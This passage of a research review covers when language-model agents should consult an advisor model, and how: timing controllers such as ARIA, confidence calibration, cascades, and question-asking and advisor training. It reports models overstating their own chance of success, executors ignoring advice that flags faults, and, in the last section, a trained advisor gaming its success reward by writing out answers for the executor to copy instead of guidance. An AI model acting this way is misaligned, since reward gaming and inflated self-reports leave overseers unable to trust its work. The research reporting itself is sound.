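and asks if the expected gain, minus a safety margin, is at least the cost of the call. This is a version of the asking rule in which the controller predicts uptake for each possible reply.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the advisor will suggest the move the agent was already going to make, a 10% chance that its reply will be unreadable, and a 20% chance that it will suggest a different move, which the agent would accept and which would add 0.05 to its return. Only the different move raises the return, so the expected gain from asking is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. With a cost of 0.005 and a margin of 0.002, the controller asks, because the gain exceeds their sum of 0.007. It would not ask if the margin were 0.006, because the sum would then be 0.011.

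To set the margin, Shihab and colleagues copied states in the simulator, continued from each copy with and without advice, and compared the actual differences with the controller's estimates. They then tested the controller on two tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions, such as going to a certain object. The advisors were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average return over 20 runs of 60 episodes, with total calls per run in brackets.

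| When the agent asks | GoToObj, 1.5B | GoToObj, 7B | GoToLocal, 1.5B | GoToLocal, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 (0) | 0.093 (0) | 0.124 (0) | 0.124 (0) |
| Always | 0.056 (3,408) | 0.057 (3,403) | 0.054 (3,413) | 0.061 (3,391) |
| When uncertain | 0.087 (557) | 0.086 (557) | 0.111 (585) | 0.111 (585) |
| When the estimate justifies it | 0.122 (75) | 0.123 (82) | 0.116 (59) | 0.117 (65) |

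Asking at every step lowered the return on both tasks by 39% to 56%, because the advisor's poor moves kept replacing the moves of a learner that was improving. Asking when uncertain also gave lower average returns than never asking, though the differences are small enough to be noise. The controller raised the return on GoToObj by about 0.03 with either advisor. On GoToLocal it did not raise the return, but it kept making about one call per episode.

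The gain on GoToObj could come from asking at the right moments or just from asking rarely. To find out which, Shihab and colleagues gave other agents the same number of calls. The controller clearly beat random timing only on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, 0.116 against 0.097. With the larger advisor the scores were 0.108 and 0.106, and on GoToLocal random timing was slightly ahead, but within the noise. An agent that used up its calls early did about as well as the controller in every case. The controller's lead over never asking also shrank with practice, and was no longer statistically significant by 500 episodes.

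The estimates were a weak point. Shihab and colleagues wanted the margin to cover 90% of errors, but where advice had a positive estimated value it covered only 47%. A separate calibration for those cases raised this to 85%. The margin needed to satisfy their formal guarantee was so wide that the controller never asked for advice. In a small artificial environment where they could calculate the true value of each call, the controller closed 47% of the gap to ideal advice with about one call every eight episodes. The method can choose good moments to ask for advice when it has accurate values to learn from, but it did not have them with a real language model.

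### From game players to language-model agents

The finding about mistakes is probably the easiest to apply to language models. A fixed supply of advice helped the student more when the teacher knew what the student was about to do, and a language-model executor can state its intended next step whenever it asks for advice. The 2026 results also suggest comparing any rule about when to ask with making the same number of calls early, as well as with asking at random times.

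Other results depend on features of the games. Each piece of advice is a single move that the student always makes, so these experiments do not test whether a student chooses to follow advice.

The games also have known rewards. A Pac-Man teacher learns its action values from the score over many games, and a simulator can replay one state with and without advice. A coding agent often gets a single pass or fail at the end of a long task, so ARIA, which applies a budget to language-model agents, needs another way to estimate whether a consultation will help. Importance may be the wrong guide for some tasks even when the action values are good. Amir and colleagues expect it to be less useful where agents can easily undo their mistakes, and suggest that unfamiliarity and uncertainty would work better there. A coding agent can usually undo a mistake with an edit.

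Finally, a student plays the same game hundreds of times and learns from each attempt, so advice in the first game can improve its play in all the later ones. A language-model executor usually does a task only once, so the success of early advising is not a reason to consult an advisor at the start of a task.

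## Tests of when language-model agents should ask

The simplest way to decide when an executor should consult an advisor is to tell it that the advisor exists and let it ask when it is unsure. This works only if the executor is less confident on the tasks it will fail. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that confidence only weakly predicts failure on long coding tasks, and researchers have tried several methods that don't rely on it.

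### Whether an executor can tell that it needs help

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 hard software tasks to three models. A second copy of each model then read that model's finished repairs, without being able to run them, and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, and its average estimate was 73%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% and estimated 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and estimated 61%.

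The estimates were too high, and they also barely separated good repairs from bad ones, so scaling them down would not be enough to fix them. The usual measure of separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The three reviewers scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Copies that saw only the task and the original code, before any work had started, scored slightly higher, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

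Estimates made during the work were not much more useful. Kaddour and colleagues had a copy of the model read the unfinished record a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and estimate the agent's chance of success. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on those it failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have asked about as often on tasks it could solve alone as on tasks it couldn't. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

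Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. The share of failed repairs that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates equally for good and bad repairs. A simple statistical correction could do the same for free. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered estimates more for bad repairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviews with this instruction cost 52 cents per task, more than twice the cost of an ordinary review.

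*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examines how models act on estimates of their own chances of success. Each model could accept or decline a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The contracts were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but they accepted too many contracts because those estimates were too high.

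An executor that applied the asking rule to such estimates would consult its advisor too rarely. Some models in the contract experiment, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more selective and earned more after seeing their earlier attempts fail, but an executor in ordinary use often gets no feedback on whether its past work succeeded.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study fell. In one experiment the working model rated itself, and in the other a fresh copy read the record with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. The trend may therefore depend on the rater and the wording of the prompt as well as the model. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes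 that self-reported confidence can help rank cases but needs correction before it is used as a probability. A rule for when to ask mainly needs a good ranking, but the ranking was also poor on the hard software tasks.

An executor could look for the mistake instead of reporting a probability. In 2024, Tyen and others found that language models could correct reasoning errors when told where the errors were, but could not find the errors themselves. Newer models still have trouble finding errors in long records. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six frontier models as judges of agent runs. On software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B identified the exact point of failure in only 17.9% and 19.1% of cases. Judging whether a run contained an error was much easier.

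Results are better in other settings. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and found the first error 65.8% of the time. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can find their own first error when they write their reasoning as separate steps, although smaller models miss it more often. Other language models produced the reference answers in that study.

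Training can also improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that was rewarded when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome. On text-based household tasks, its early estimates became usable for predicting failure, and its success rate did not suffer. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. Its estimates are therefore enough to choose a model for each task, but less useful for deciding when to ask for advice during one.

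### How ARIA decides

ARIA, a controller from Sowietzki and colleagues, uses only what an observer can see in the workflow, not the executor's confidence. It learns from experience when advice has helped.

ARIA runs on Magentic-One, a framework in which an orchestrator model sends instructions to the executor. ARIA can call the advisor only at three kinds of moment, which Sowietzki and colleagues call contact points: before each new instruction, when the orchestrator is about to replan after progress stalls, and just before the executor delivers its result. At each contact point, ARIA either consults the advisor or stays silent. If it consults, the advisor reads the task and the full record so far and suggests next steps, which the orchestrator passes on to the executor. If the advisor objects just before delivery, the executor revises its result once more.

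To make the choice, ARIA reduces the situation to three facts:

- how far the work has got, which is the first contact point, the second or third, any later one, or delivery;
- whether the latest output contains an error, contains no error, or doesn't exist yet;
- whether the advisor has already given advice on this task.

These have four, three and two possible values, so there are 24 states. An agent fixing an invoice bug and an agent fixing a login bug are in the same state if both are late in the task, have clean output and have had no advice. This throws away most of the information but lets ARIA learn from few tasks.

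ARIA scores each finished task by its return:

return = success − κ × number of consultations

Sowietzki and colleagues score each task 1 for success or 0 for failure, then subtract a penalty, κ, for each consultation. They set κ by dividing the average cost of one consultation by the average cost per task of consulting at every contact point, then multiplying by an adjustable factor. On SWE-bench Verified, one consultation cost 4.9 cents, consulting at every contact point cost 16.6 cents per task, and the factor was 0.10, so κ was about 0.029. A task with three consultations therefore scores 0.91 if solved and −0.09 if failed.

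ARIA learns through a method called Monte Carlo control. After a task ends, it scores each choice it made by the task's final success or failure, minus a penalty for any consultations from that point on. For each state, it keeps the average scores for consulting and for not consulting, and it comes to prefer the choice with the higher average.

Suppose ARIA has reached a certain state in twenty tasks and made no later consultations in any of them. It consulted in ten, of which six succeeded, and stayed silent in the other ten, of which four succeeded. After subtracting 0.029 for the consultation, the average is 0.6 − 0.029 = 0.571 for consulting and 0.4 for silence, so ARIA consults. This is the asking rule with measured outcomes instead of estimates. The average for consulting already allows for imperfect uptake because it includes tasks with any advice the executor ignored.

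On SWE-bench, ARIA trained on about 150 runs over roughly 50 tasks. It chose at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, so that it would try both options in each state. Sowietzki and colleagues then froze the table of averages and tested it on new tasks, with at most four consultations per task. Gemini 3 Flash was the executor and Gemini 3.1 Pro the advisor.

### What better timing gained

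Sowietzki and colleagues tested ARIA on SWE-bench, on the varied command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They compared it with five simpler ways of timing advice. One consulted the advisor at random moments, another at every contact point until the four calls ran out, and a third once at the start. The fourth was a fixed schedule that followed Anthropic's recommendations, with consultations near the beginning and end of a task and when work stalled. In the fifth, the orchestrator itself chose when to consult the advisor. The table also includes two cascades, FrugalGPT and AutoMix, and the router RouteLLM. It gives the success rate and the cost of one pass through the test set, averaged over three passes.

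| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Advisor alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Fixed schedule | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| Every contact point | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
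| Random moments | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Orchestrator chooses | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Once at the start | 24.0%, $10.90 | 24.0%, $11.34 | 70.0%, $5.69 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3%, $22.61 | 22.0%, $11.10 | 78.3%, $7.02 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| AutoMix | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA solved 48% of the tasks, recovering 30 of the 44 percentage points (68.2%) between the weaker agent and the advisor. It cost $22.09, compared with $11.48 for the weaker agent alone and $45.90 for the advisor alone, so it added 30.8% of the extra cost of using the advisor for every task. Sending tasks to the advisor at random would cost $34.95 for the same success rate, because 68.2% of them would have to be sent. ARIA recovered 44.4% of the gap for 29.6% of the extra cost on Terminal-Bench,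 and 80.6% for 15.5% on τ²-bench.

The comparison with asking at random moments is the best evidence that timing matters. On SWE-bench, agents solved 28.0% of tasks when they asked at random moments (2.53 consultations per task) and 48.0% with ARIA (2.78 per task). The extra 0.25 consultations per task are too few to explain the 20-point difference.

Consulting at every contact point solved only 34.0% of tasks, but an average task had between five and six contact points, so the agent often used up its four calls before delivery. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, success rose by 20.7 points to 54.7%, above ARIA's rate, so the lower result doesn't show that more advice did harm. The ten-call version cost $27.81, used nearly twice as many consultations, and was about as efficient as ARIA, measured by gap recovered minus cost share. On τ²-bench, by contrast, raising the limit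 lowered success and made the pair less cost-effective than a random mixture of the two models.

ARIA made 53.5% of its SWE-bench consultations just before delivery. It had made some choices at random during training, so Sowietzki and colleagues could compare consulting with not consulting in the same state. Just before delivery, with clean output and no earlier advice, consulting raised the success rate by an estimated 54 points (95% interval 15 to 85). Part of this gain may come from the extra round of revision that follows an objection. Sowietzki and colleagues did not test giving the executor another round without an advisor.

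A single consultation at the start was associated with much smaller gains of six points on SWE-bench, which is within the variation between passes, and three points on Terminal-Bench. These results don't clearly show the large benefit that early advice gave game-playing students. But the best time to consult varies by task. On τ²-bench, 82.2% of ARIA's consultations came in the middle of the work, after the third contact point and before delivery.

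When the orchestrator decided for itself when to ask, it called the advisor only 0.41 times per task on SWE-bench, and 77% of those calls came in the last third of the work. It solved 29.3% of tasks, little more than with randomly timed calls. On τ²-bench, about half a call per task raised success from 72.5% to 87.5% for an extra $1.09, closing 58% of the gap for 6% of the extra cost. A model's own judgement about when to ask can therefore be good value on some tasks, even if it asks too rarely to get the full benefit.

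ARIA's lead over the fixed schedule is less secure. On SWE-bench the difference is 6.7 points, or about three tasks in fifty, and each method's score varied by around three points between passes. On Terminal-Bench they tied at 34.7%, but each solved 12 attempts that the other failed, so they helped with different tasks. ARIA cost about 9% less there, which is within the variation between passes. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that a learned policy helps most when similar decisions recur, and Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common. The team had also removed training tasks that neither model ever solved, but such tasks made up 30% of the Terminal-Bench test set. ARIA could spend money on advice for them that was unlikely to help.

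The learned policies were not very stable either. Sowietzki and colleagues trained ARIA three times on each benchmark, and the three SWE-bench policies made the same choice in only 10 of the 17 possible states. Each new domain also needs its own training, which the costs in the table leave out. At test prices, 150 training runs would cost about $66, and running both models on the 100 candidate tasks used to select the training set would cost about $115 more. If ARIA saves $12.86 per fifty tasks compared with a random mixture, recovering these costs would take roughly 700 tasks. A fixed schedule costs nothing to train, so it is the better starting point for an operator with few tasks or very mixed ones. All of these results come from one pair of models. Models closer in ability, or an executor that follows advice more readily, might need different timing.

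### Advice that the executor ignored

Sowietzki and colleagues found that the main causes of failure on SWE-bench changed as the timing of advice improved. When the executor worked alone, 86% of failures occurred because it did not check its work properly. That share fell to 68% with advice at random moments, 46% with the fixed schedule and 34% with ARIA. The share caused by ignored advice rose from 16% with random timing to 47% with the fixed schedule and 58% with ARIA.

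The number of failures from ignored advice rose, so their larger share isn't only due to other failures becoming rarer. The percentages imply about 16 such failures in 150 attempts under random timing and about 44 in 150 under ARIA. One likely reason is that ARIA often consults just before delivery. A faulty repair counts as poor checking if an executor working alone submits it, but as ignored advice if the executor submits it after the advisor has pointed out the fault. Better timing gave the executor more chances to correct its mistakes, but the executor didn't use all of them.

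A language model sorted the failures, and the human reviewers agreed with it in 35 of 40 cases overall but only 7 of 10 for ARIA, so the 58% is approximate. On τ²-bench, the rate of ignored advice stayed below 7%, so the problem may occur only in certain kinds of task.

### Routing, cascades and handing the task over

An operator who can't rely on the executor to follow advice could use a router or a cascade instead. Of the two cascades in the table, FrugalGPT scores the small model's attempt, while AutoMix has the small model verify its own answer. On SWE-bench, the router RouteLLM and FrugalGPT spent slightly more than ARIA and solved 30.0% and 31.3% of tasks, against ARIA's 48.0%. AutoMix solved 52.0% but cost $59.68, more than using the advisor alone, which solved 62.0%.

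The billing records show that AutoMix's self-check worked badly. On Terminal-Bench, the small model failed about 118 of 150 attempts, but AutoMix sent only 9 to the stronger model. On τ²-bench, the small model failed only about 33 of 120 attempts, but AutoMix sent 98. An executor deciding when to ask for advice has the same weakness in self-assessment. Unnecessary escalation costs more in a cascade, because the stronger model makes a second full attempt instead of giving advice.

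A system can also hand over partway through, before the small model has wasted a full attempt. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a stopping problem. In the simplest version, the small model compares handing over now with finishing alone. It should hand over if its probability of success falls below

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ the cost of handing over, L the loss from a wrong answer, and κ now the small model's cost per step. If the stronger model is right 80% of the time, handing over costs $1, a wrong answer costs $20 and twenty steps remain at 4 cents each, the threshold is 0.80 − 0.05 + 0.04 = 79%. At the last step it is 75%. The best possible policy also takes into account that another step may reveal whether the attempt is going well, which can make it worth waiting.

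Shaikh proves that the calibration of estimated probabilities limits the extra cost of using them in such a rule. He therefore argues that developers should improve calibration before refining the decision rule, and recommends learning the probability of success from labelled past attempts instead of using the model's raw uncertainty. In a small test, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter model mid-answer did better, at equal cost, than a system that decided whether to hand over after the answer was complete. The test used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate policy works.

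*LEASH* (2026) applies handover to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It uses one uncertainty score to choose which model starts, decide when to hand over to the stronger model, and monitor that model afterwards. The score estimates the weak agent's risk of failure, not the benefit of handing over. The paper acknowledges this as a limitation, since both models may struggle with the same task.

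### Training a model to ask

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a high risk of failure is a poor signal for when to ask for help within a task. The agent did household tasks in a simulated home, where a person gave ambiguous hints and objects could move. At any step, a helper program could have a stronger model choose the action. Both models had 3 billion parameters, but the stronger one had been trained on better examples. On the harder tasks, the agent succeeded 30.0% of the time alone and 67.5% of the time when the stronger model chose every action, which took an average of 7.8 interventions per task.

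Min and colleagues first trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each state, and used low estimates to trigger help from a stronger model. The estimates predicted well which tasks the agent would fail, but were bad at choosing the steps at which to intervene. With about one intervention per task, the agent succeeded 42.5% of the time, against 47.5% when help came at random. The difference is only two of the 40 test tasks, but a pattern in the records may explain it. The stronger model would improve the situation slightly and hand back control, the weaker one would get into difficulty again, and the two kept alternating without progress.

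The helper needed to know what would happen after the intervention. Min and colleagues recorded many attempts with help at random steps and used them to estimate how each state leads to the next, with and without help. From these estimates they calculated when to ask at a given price r per intervention. The helper should ask when

gain in success > r × expected additional interventions

The right-hand side includes later requests, so help is penalized more when it leads straight back into difficulty. The researchers could meet a limit on interventions by adjusting r and repeating the calculation, without collecting more data. They then trained the helper to imitate the resulting decisions. It reached 62.5% success with 1.0 intervention per task, achieving 87% of the gain from having the stronger model act throughout. Under similar limits, helping at selected steps also did better than handing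 over the rest of the task.

In that system, as in ARIA, the helper is a separate model. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains the small model itself to ask. While working on a mathematics problem, the small model can write a command that requests a certain number of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce) from a larger model. The larger model continues the answer for that length, and then the small model takes over again.

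The small model first learns the form of the command from examples with requests inserted at random places. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to use the command. For each problem it makes a group of attempts, and the reward depends on how the group did:

- If any attempt succeeds without help, unaided successes earn 1.5, while successes with help earn 1 minus the share of the answer that the larger model wrote.
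- If only attempts with help succeed, they earn that same reduced reward, and attempts that didn't ask lose 1 point.
- If every attempt fails, those that asked earn a small reward for trying.

With this training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 42.5%. The larger model scored 54.1% alone, so the pair closed about 60% of the gap. The larger model wrote only 1.07% of the tokens, not counting the text it had to read before each contribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a larger model reached 44.1%, so most of the gain came with access to help. A simpler reward, which subtracts the larger model's share of the answer from the score, reached 49.3% with 0.43% of the tokens, so the more complicated scheme added very little for this model.

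Training of this kind needs many problems with answers that a program can check. Huang and colleagues also kept only problems that the larger model solved at least half the time, so the small model had little chance to learn when asking is pointless. Neither their system nor the household agent tests whether the weaker model acts on advice, because the stronger model writes part of the answer or chooses the action itself. Sowietzki and colleagues mention SWE-Protégé, which is closer to consultation. It trains a small software-engineering agent to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the guidance it gets.

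## Tests of what to ask and what makes advice usable

In one design, the executor writes a question for its advisor, as the small coding agent did when it asked how to tell which module was at fault. In the other, used by Anthropic's advisor tool, software forwards the executor's whole transcript to the advisor, and the executor writes nothing.

A written question is short and points to the difficulty, but it can leave out a fact the advisor needs. Suppose the shop's prices come from a supplier's file that lists them in tenths of a cent. The agent opened that file an hour ago and saw nothing odd, so its question about the two modules doesn't mention the file, and the advisor has no reason to suspect it.

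The transcript includes the file, but the advisor has to find it and work out where the executor is stuck. Reading the whole transcript also costs more. At $5 per million tokens, a 60,000-token transcript costs 30 cents to read, while a 600-token question costs 0.3 cents. If the transcript is too long for the advisor's context window, software has to shorten it and may cut the line about tenths of a cent.

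A developer can also send both. Each experiment below uses a single design, so none of them shows which design works better for the same executor and task.

### Expected information gain

To choose between questions, an executor can estimate how much each answer would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely causes of a bug have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes/no answers can single out one of them. The expected information gain of a question is

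expected information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the cause)

The first term is large when the executor can't predict the answer. The second term removes unpredictability unrelated to the cause, such as the advisor's random mistakes, and is zero if the cause fully determines the answer.

With eight equally likely causes, a yes/no question that splits them into four and four yields 1 bit whatever the answer. A question that picks out a single cause yields 3 bits if the answer is yes, which happens one time in eight. A "no" leaves seven causes and yields 0.19 bits. The expected gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. An executor that halves the list each time always finds the cause in three questions, while one that tries the causes one by one needs 4.4 on average and sometimes seven.

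An unreliable advisor lowers these figures. If it answers correctly 85% of the time, the even split yields only 0.39 bits. If it can only guess, its answer provides no information, so the small agent was right not to ask which module was at fault.

The most informative question is not always the most useful one. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) points out that the rule of asking the most informative question is based only on the next answer, not on the final score. If two causes need the same repair, a question that distinguishes them yields information but doesn't improve the repair.

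The calculation also needs a list of possible causes and their probabilities. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that such a list can't be obtained for open-ended tasks, such as finding out a patient's condition. It instead trains a model to seek the information that experts sought in recorded conversations, on the assumption that experienced people ask informative questions.

### Students that question a teacher

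*INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models can learn by asking questions. A teacher model had a document that the student model had never seen, such as a news article or a film plot. The student asked five questions and took a nine-question quiz on the document after each answer. The experiment covered 1,347 documents and images, all newer than the models' training data.

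On the text documents, a GPT-4o mini student scored 48% before the dialogue and 74% after asking five questions. A student that read a summary written by the larger GPT-4o, and asked no questions, scored 79%. Asking questions after reading the summary raised the score to 81%, compared with 90% for a model that had the document. The student had to ask without knowing what the document contained, so a general summary was more useful than five answers. An executor that doesn't know what it has overlooked has a similar problem choosing what to ask.

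A stronger teacher made little difference. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a 70-billion-parameter one changed the small student's scores by −0.5 to +1.5 points. The greater ability probably helped little because both teachers could look up the answers in the document.

Kendapadi and colleagues also gave the small student dialogues in which the 70-billion-parameter model had been the student. The small student's scores were within three points of those it got with its own dialogues, so the information in the dialogue seems to have mattered more than which model asked for it. The paper concludes that reading another model's dialogue can't replace asking one's own questions, but these scores suggest otherwise.

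These quizzes test whether facts pass from one model to another. *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to consultation by having student models with 7 billion parameters ask a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, for help with problems in school mathematics and programming. The teacher could solve the problems, but the student usually couldn't. The teacher had instructions not to reveal the answer.

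Ambati and colleagues generated several possible questions at each turn, sent each one to the teacher, and measured how often the student solved the problem after reading the reply. They then trained the student to imitate the best question and avoid the others. This method needs no list of possible causes, and nobody has to judge whether a question is well phrased.

A problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct. After one exchange on mathematics, the Qwen2.5-7B student solved 51% of problems without this training, 71% after training on its own best questions, and 78% after training on questions from a larger model. After five exchanges, all three versions solved between 95% and 97%, so the training mainly helped the student ask useful questions sooner. On programming, the training gave this student no significant gain, although a Mistral student improved by 5 to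 7 points on average.

On programming tasks, showing the teacher an attempt helped the Qwen student more than training it to ask better questions did. In one version, the student wrote a full solution partway through the dialogue, and the teacher commented on it after seeing the test results. The success rate was 68% with this step and 57% without it. An executor can likewise send its failed attempt with its question. But the teacher here saw results from the tests used to grade solutions, and an executor often doesn't have those.

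The mathematics gains may have come because the dialogue gave the student room to reason, rather than from the advice. The student had to give its final answers without showing any working. It improved almost as much when the teacher was another copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

### Rewards for good questions

Li and colleagues wrote a small program that tracks the probability of each possibility and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it. In one task, the model has to work out three hidden logic circuits after seeing only 18 of their 24 combined output bits. Training raised the share of puzzles it solved from zero to 93%, compared with 100% for the program. In a word-guessing game, the average number of guesses fell from 32 to 3.4.

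The choice of questions mattered. Models that imitated the program did better than models that imitated a version of it that asked random questions. They also did better than models that learned from a 70-billion-parameter language model.

However, asking good questions was not always enough. In a film-recommendation task, models that copied only the program's questions learned a lot about the user but failed to use that information to make a good recommendation. They improved when they also learned to write down what they currently believed about the user's tastes. None of this transferred to an unfamiliar kind of task. The tasks also had known possibilities and reliable answers, which an executor fixing a software bug rarely has.

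Other researchers have tried to extend information gain to open-ended questions. *GuessingGame* (2025) estimates it for free-form questions about a hidden object and reports that an increase of one standard deviation in information gain is associated with a 43% shorter game. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) uses the reduction in entropy as a reward for a model that asks users what they want in a scientific chart.

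*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) uses a simpler reward, given when the answer to the model's question reveals a fact it was missing. Scoring the long final document instead would give too little feedback early in training, when useful questions are rare. But a missing fact can be irrelevant to the task, so the simpler reward may encourage questions that don't help.

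*StreamDuo* (2026), a system that comments on video games, measures whether an answer helps a particular model. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of a human commentator's next line, once with the answer and once without it. The answer has little value if the model could already have produced the line or if the answer doesn't make the line more likely. This measure resembles the improvement term q − p in the asking rule. It also means that the same question can be worth asking for one executor but not for another.

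### Training an advisor on the executor's results

The advisor's reply can matter as much as the executor's question. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues at Nebius, 2026) describes Caddie, a method that trains the advisor and leaves the executor unchanged. The advisor, which they call a critic, is a Qwen3-4B model, so it is no stronger than the executors it advises.

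In training, an executor (also Qwen3-4B) starts a task and pauses at a randomly chosen step. The advisor reads the record so far and writes 16 pieces of advice. The executor then continues from that step once with each correctly formatted piece. Advice earns 1 if the executor succeeds and 0 if it fails. Advice in the wrong format earns −1 and is never tried.

Training then makes the advisor more likely to write advice that did better than the rest of its group. The size of the adjustment depends on

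advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful piece of advice has an advantage of about 1.7, and each unsuccessful one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the method discards the group because it can't be used to tell which advice was better.

Polezhaev and colleagues describe three protocols for when the advice arrives:

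- At a random step within a set range, or at one fixed step.
- At every step with a fixed probability.
- When the executor asks for it.

Training used a random step. In the main tests, the executor could request advice up to three times per task, and its instructions encouraged it to do so. Each request was empty, because in this design the advisor reads the history and the executor can't include a question.

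The table gives the success rates of the Qwen3-4B executor. MuSiQue questions require linking two to four facts, which the executor has to find either in 20 supplied passages or in Wikipedia. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text. Each column has its own trained advisor, and the untrained advisors relied on written instructions alone.

| Advisor | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
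|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

Kimi K3, a much stronger general model, scored 38.56% working alone on the supplied passages. As an advisor without special training, it closed 45% of the gap between the small executor's score and its own. The trained 4-billion-parameter advisor raised the same executor's score above what Kimi K3 achieved alone. With Wikipedia, however, the executor scored only two points higher with the trained advisor than with Kimi K3 as its advisor, which is within the margin of error.

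### When a stronger advisor lowers success

Kimi K3's advice helped the small executor in the table above, but often harmed stronger ones. The next table compares the two advisors when paired with other executors, and adds three tests that the advisor was not trained on. DeepDive covers web research, and the other two cover customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Executor and test | No advisor | Kimi K3, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained |
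|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MuSiQue passages | 28.44% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue passages | 46.63% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue passages | 38.56% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepDive | 48.83% | 41.80% | 49.80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shop | 50.31% | 59.69% | 58.12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.38% | 62.50% | 78.12% |

On the airline tasks, advice from Kimi K3 lowered the success rate of another copy of Kimi K3 by eight points and that of Qwen3.8-27B by twelve. Kimi K3 was the best advisor on the shop tasks, so it was not a bad advisor in general. The airline test has only 20 tasks, though each figure averages eight attempts at every task.

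One of the published airline examples suggests how this can happen. A customer wanted the cheapest route from Atlanta to Philadelphia. The executor had priced a connection through Chicago at $216, and the advisor, Kimi K3, advised it to book at once without asking for further confirmation, although a connection through New York cost $207. The advisor had the full transcript but accepted the executor's plan.

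The most useful advice also differed between executors. On DeepDive, the small Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and did best after advice to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and did best after advice to stop and answer. These comparisons suggest that advice suited to a weak executor can waste a stronger one's time, but they don't prove that the advice caused the difference, because the executors chose when to ask.

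Timing also had a large effect. In a test that gave Qwen3-4B one piece of advice at a fixed step, it scored 17.75% on the supplied passages when the advice came at the third step and 30.88% when it came at the fourth. The first score is below the 21.56% it scored alone in the main test.

### Guidance or answers

Caddie rewards success, so an advisor can earn the reward by solving the task and telling the executor the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues found that in mathematics, after a few hundred training steps, the advisor increasingly wrote out solutions for the executor to follow. No hint can earn more than a correct solution that the executor always copies, because that solution gets the maximum reward every time.

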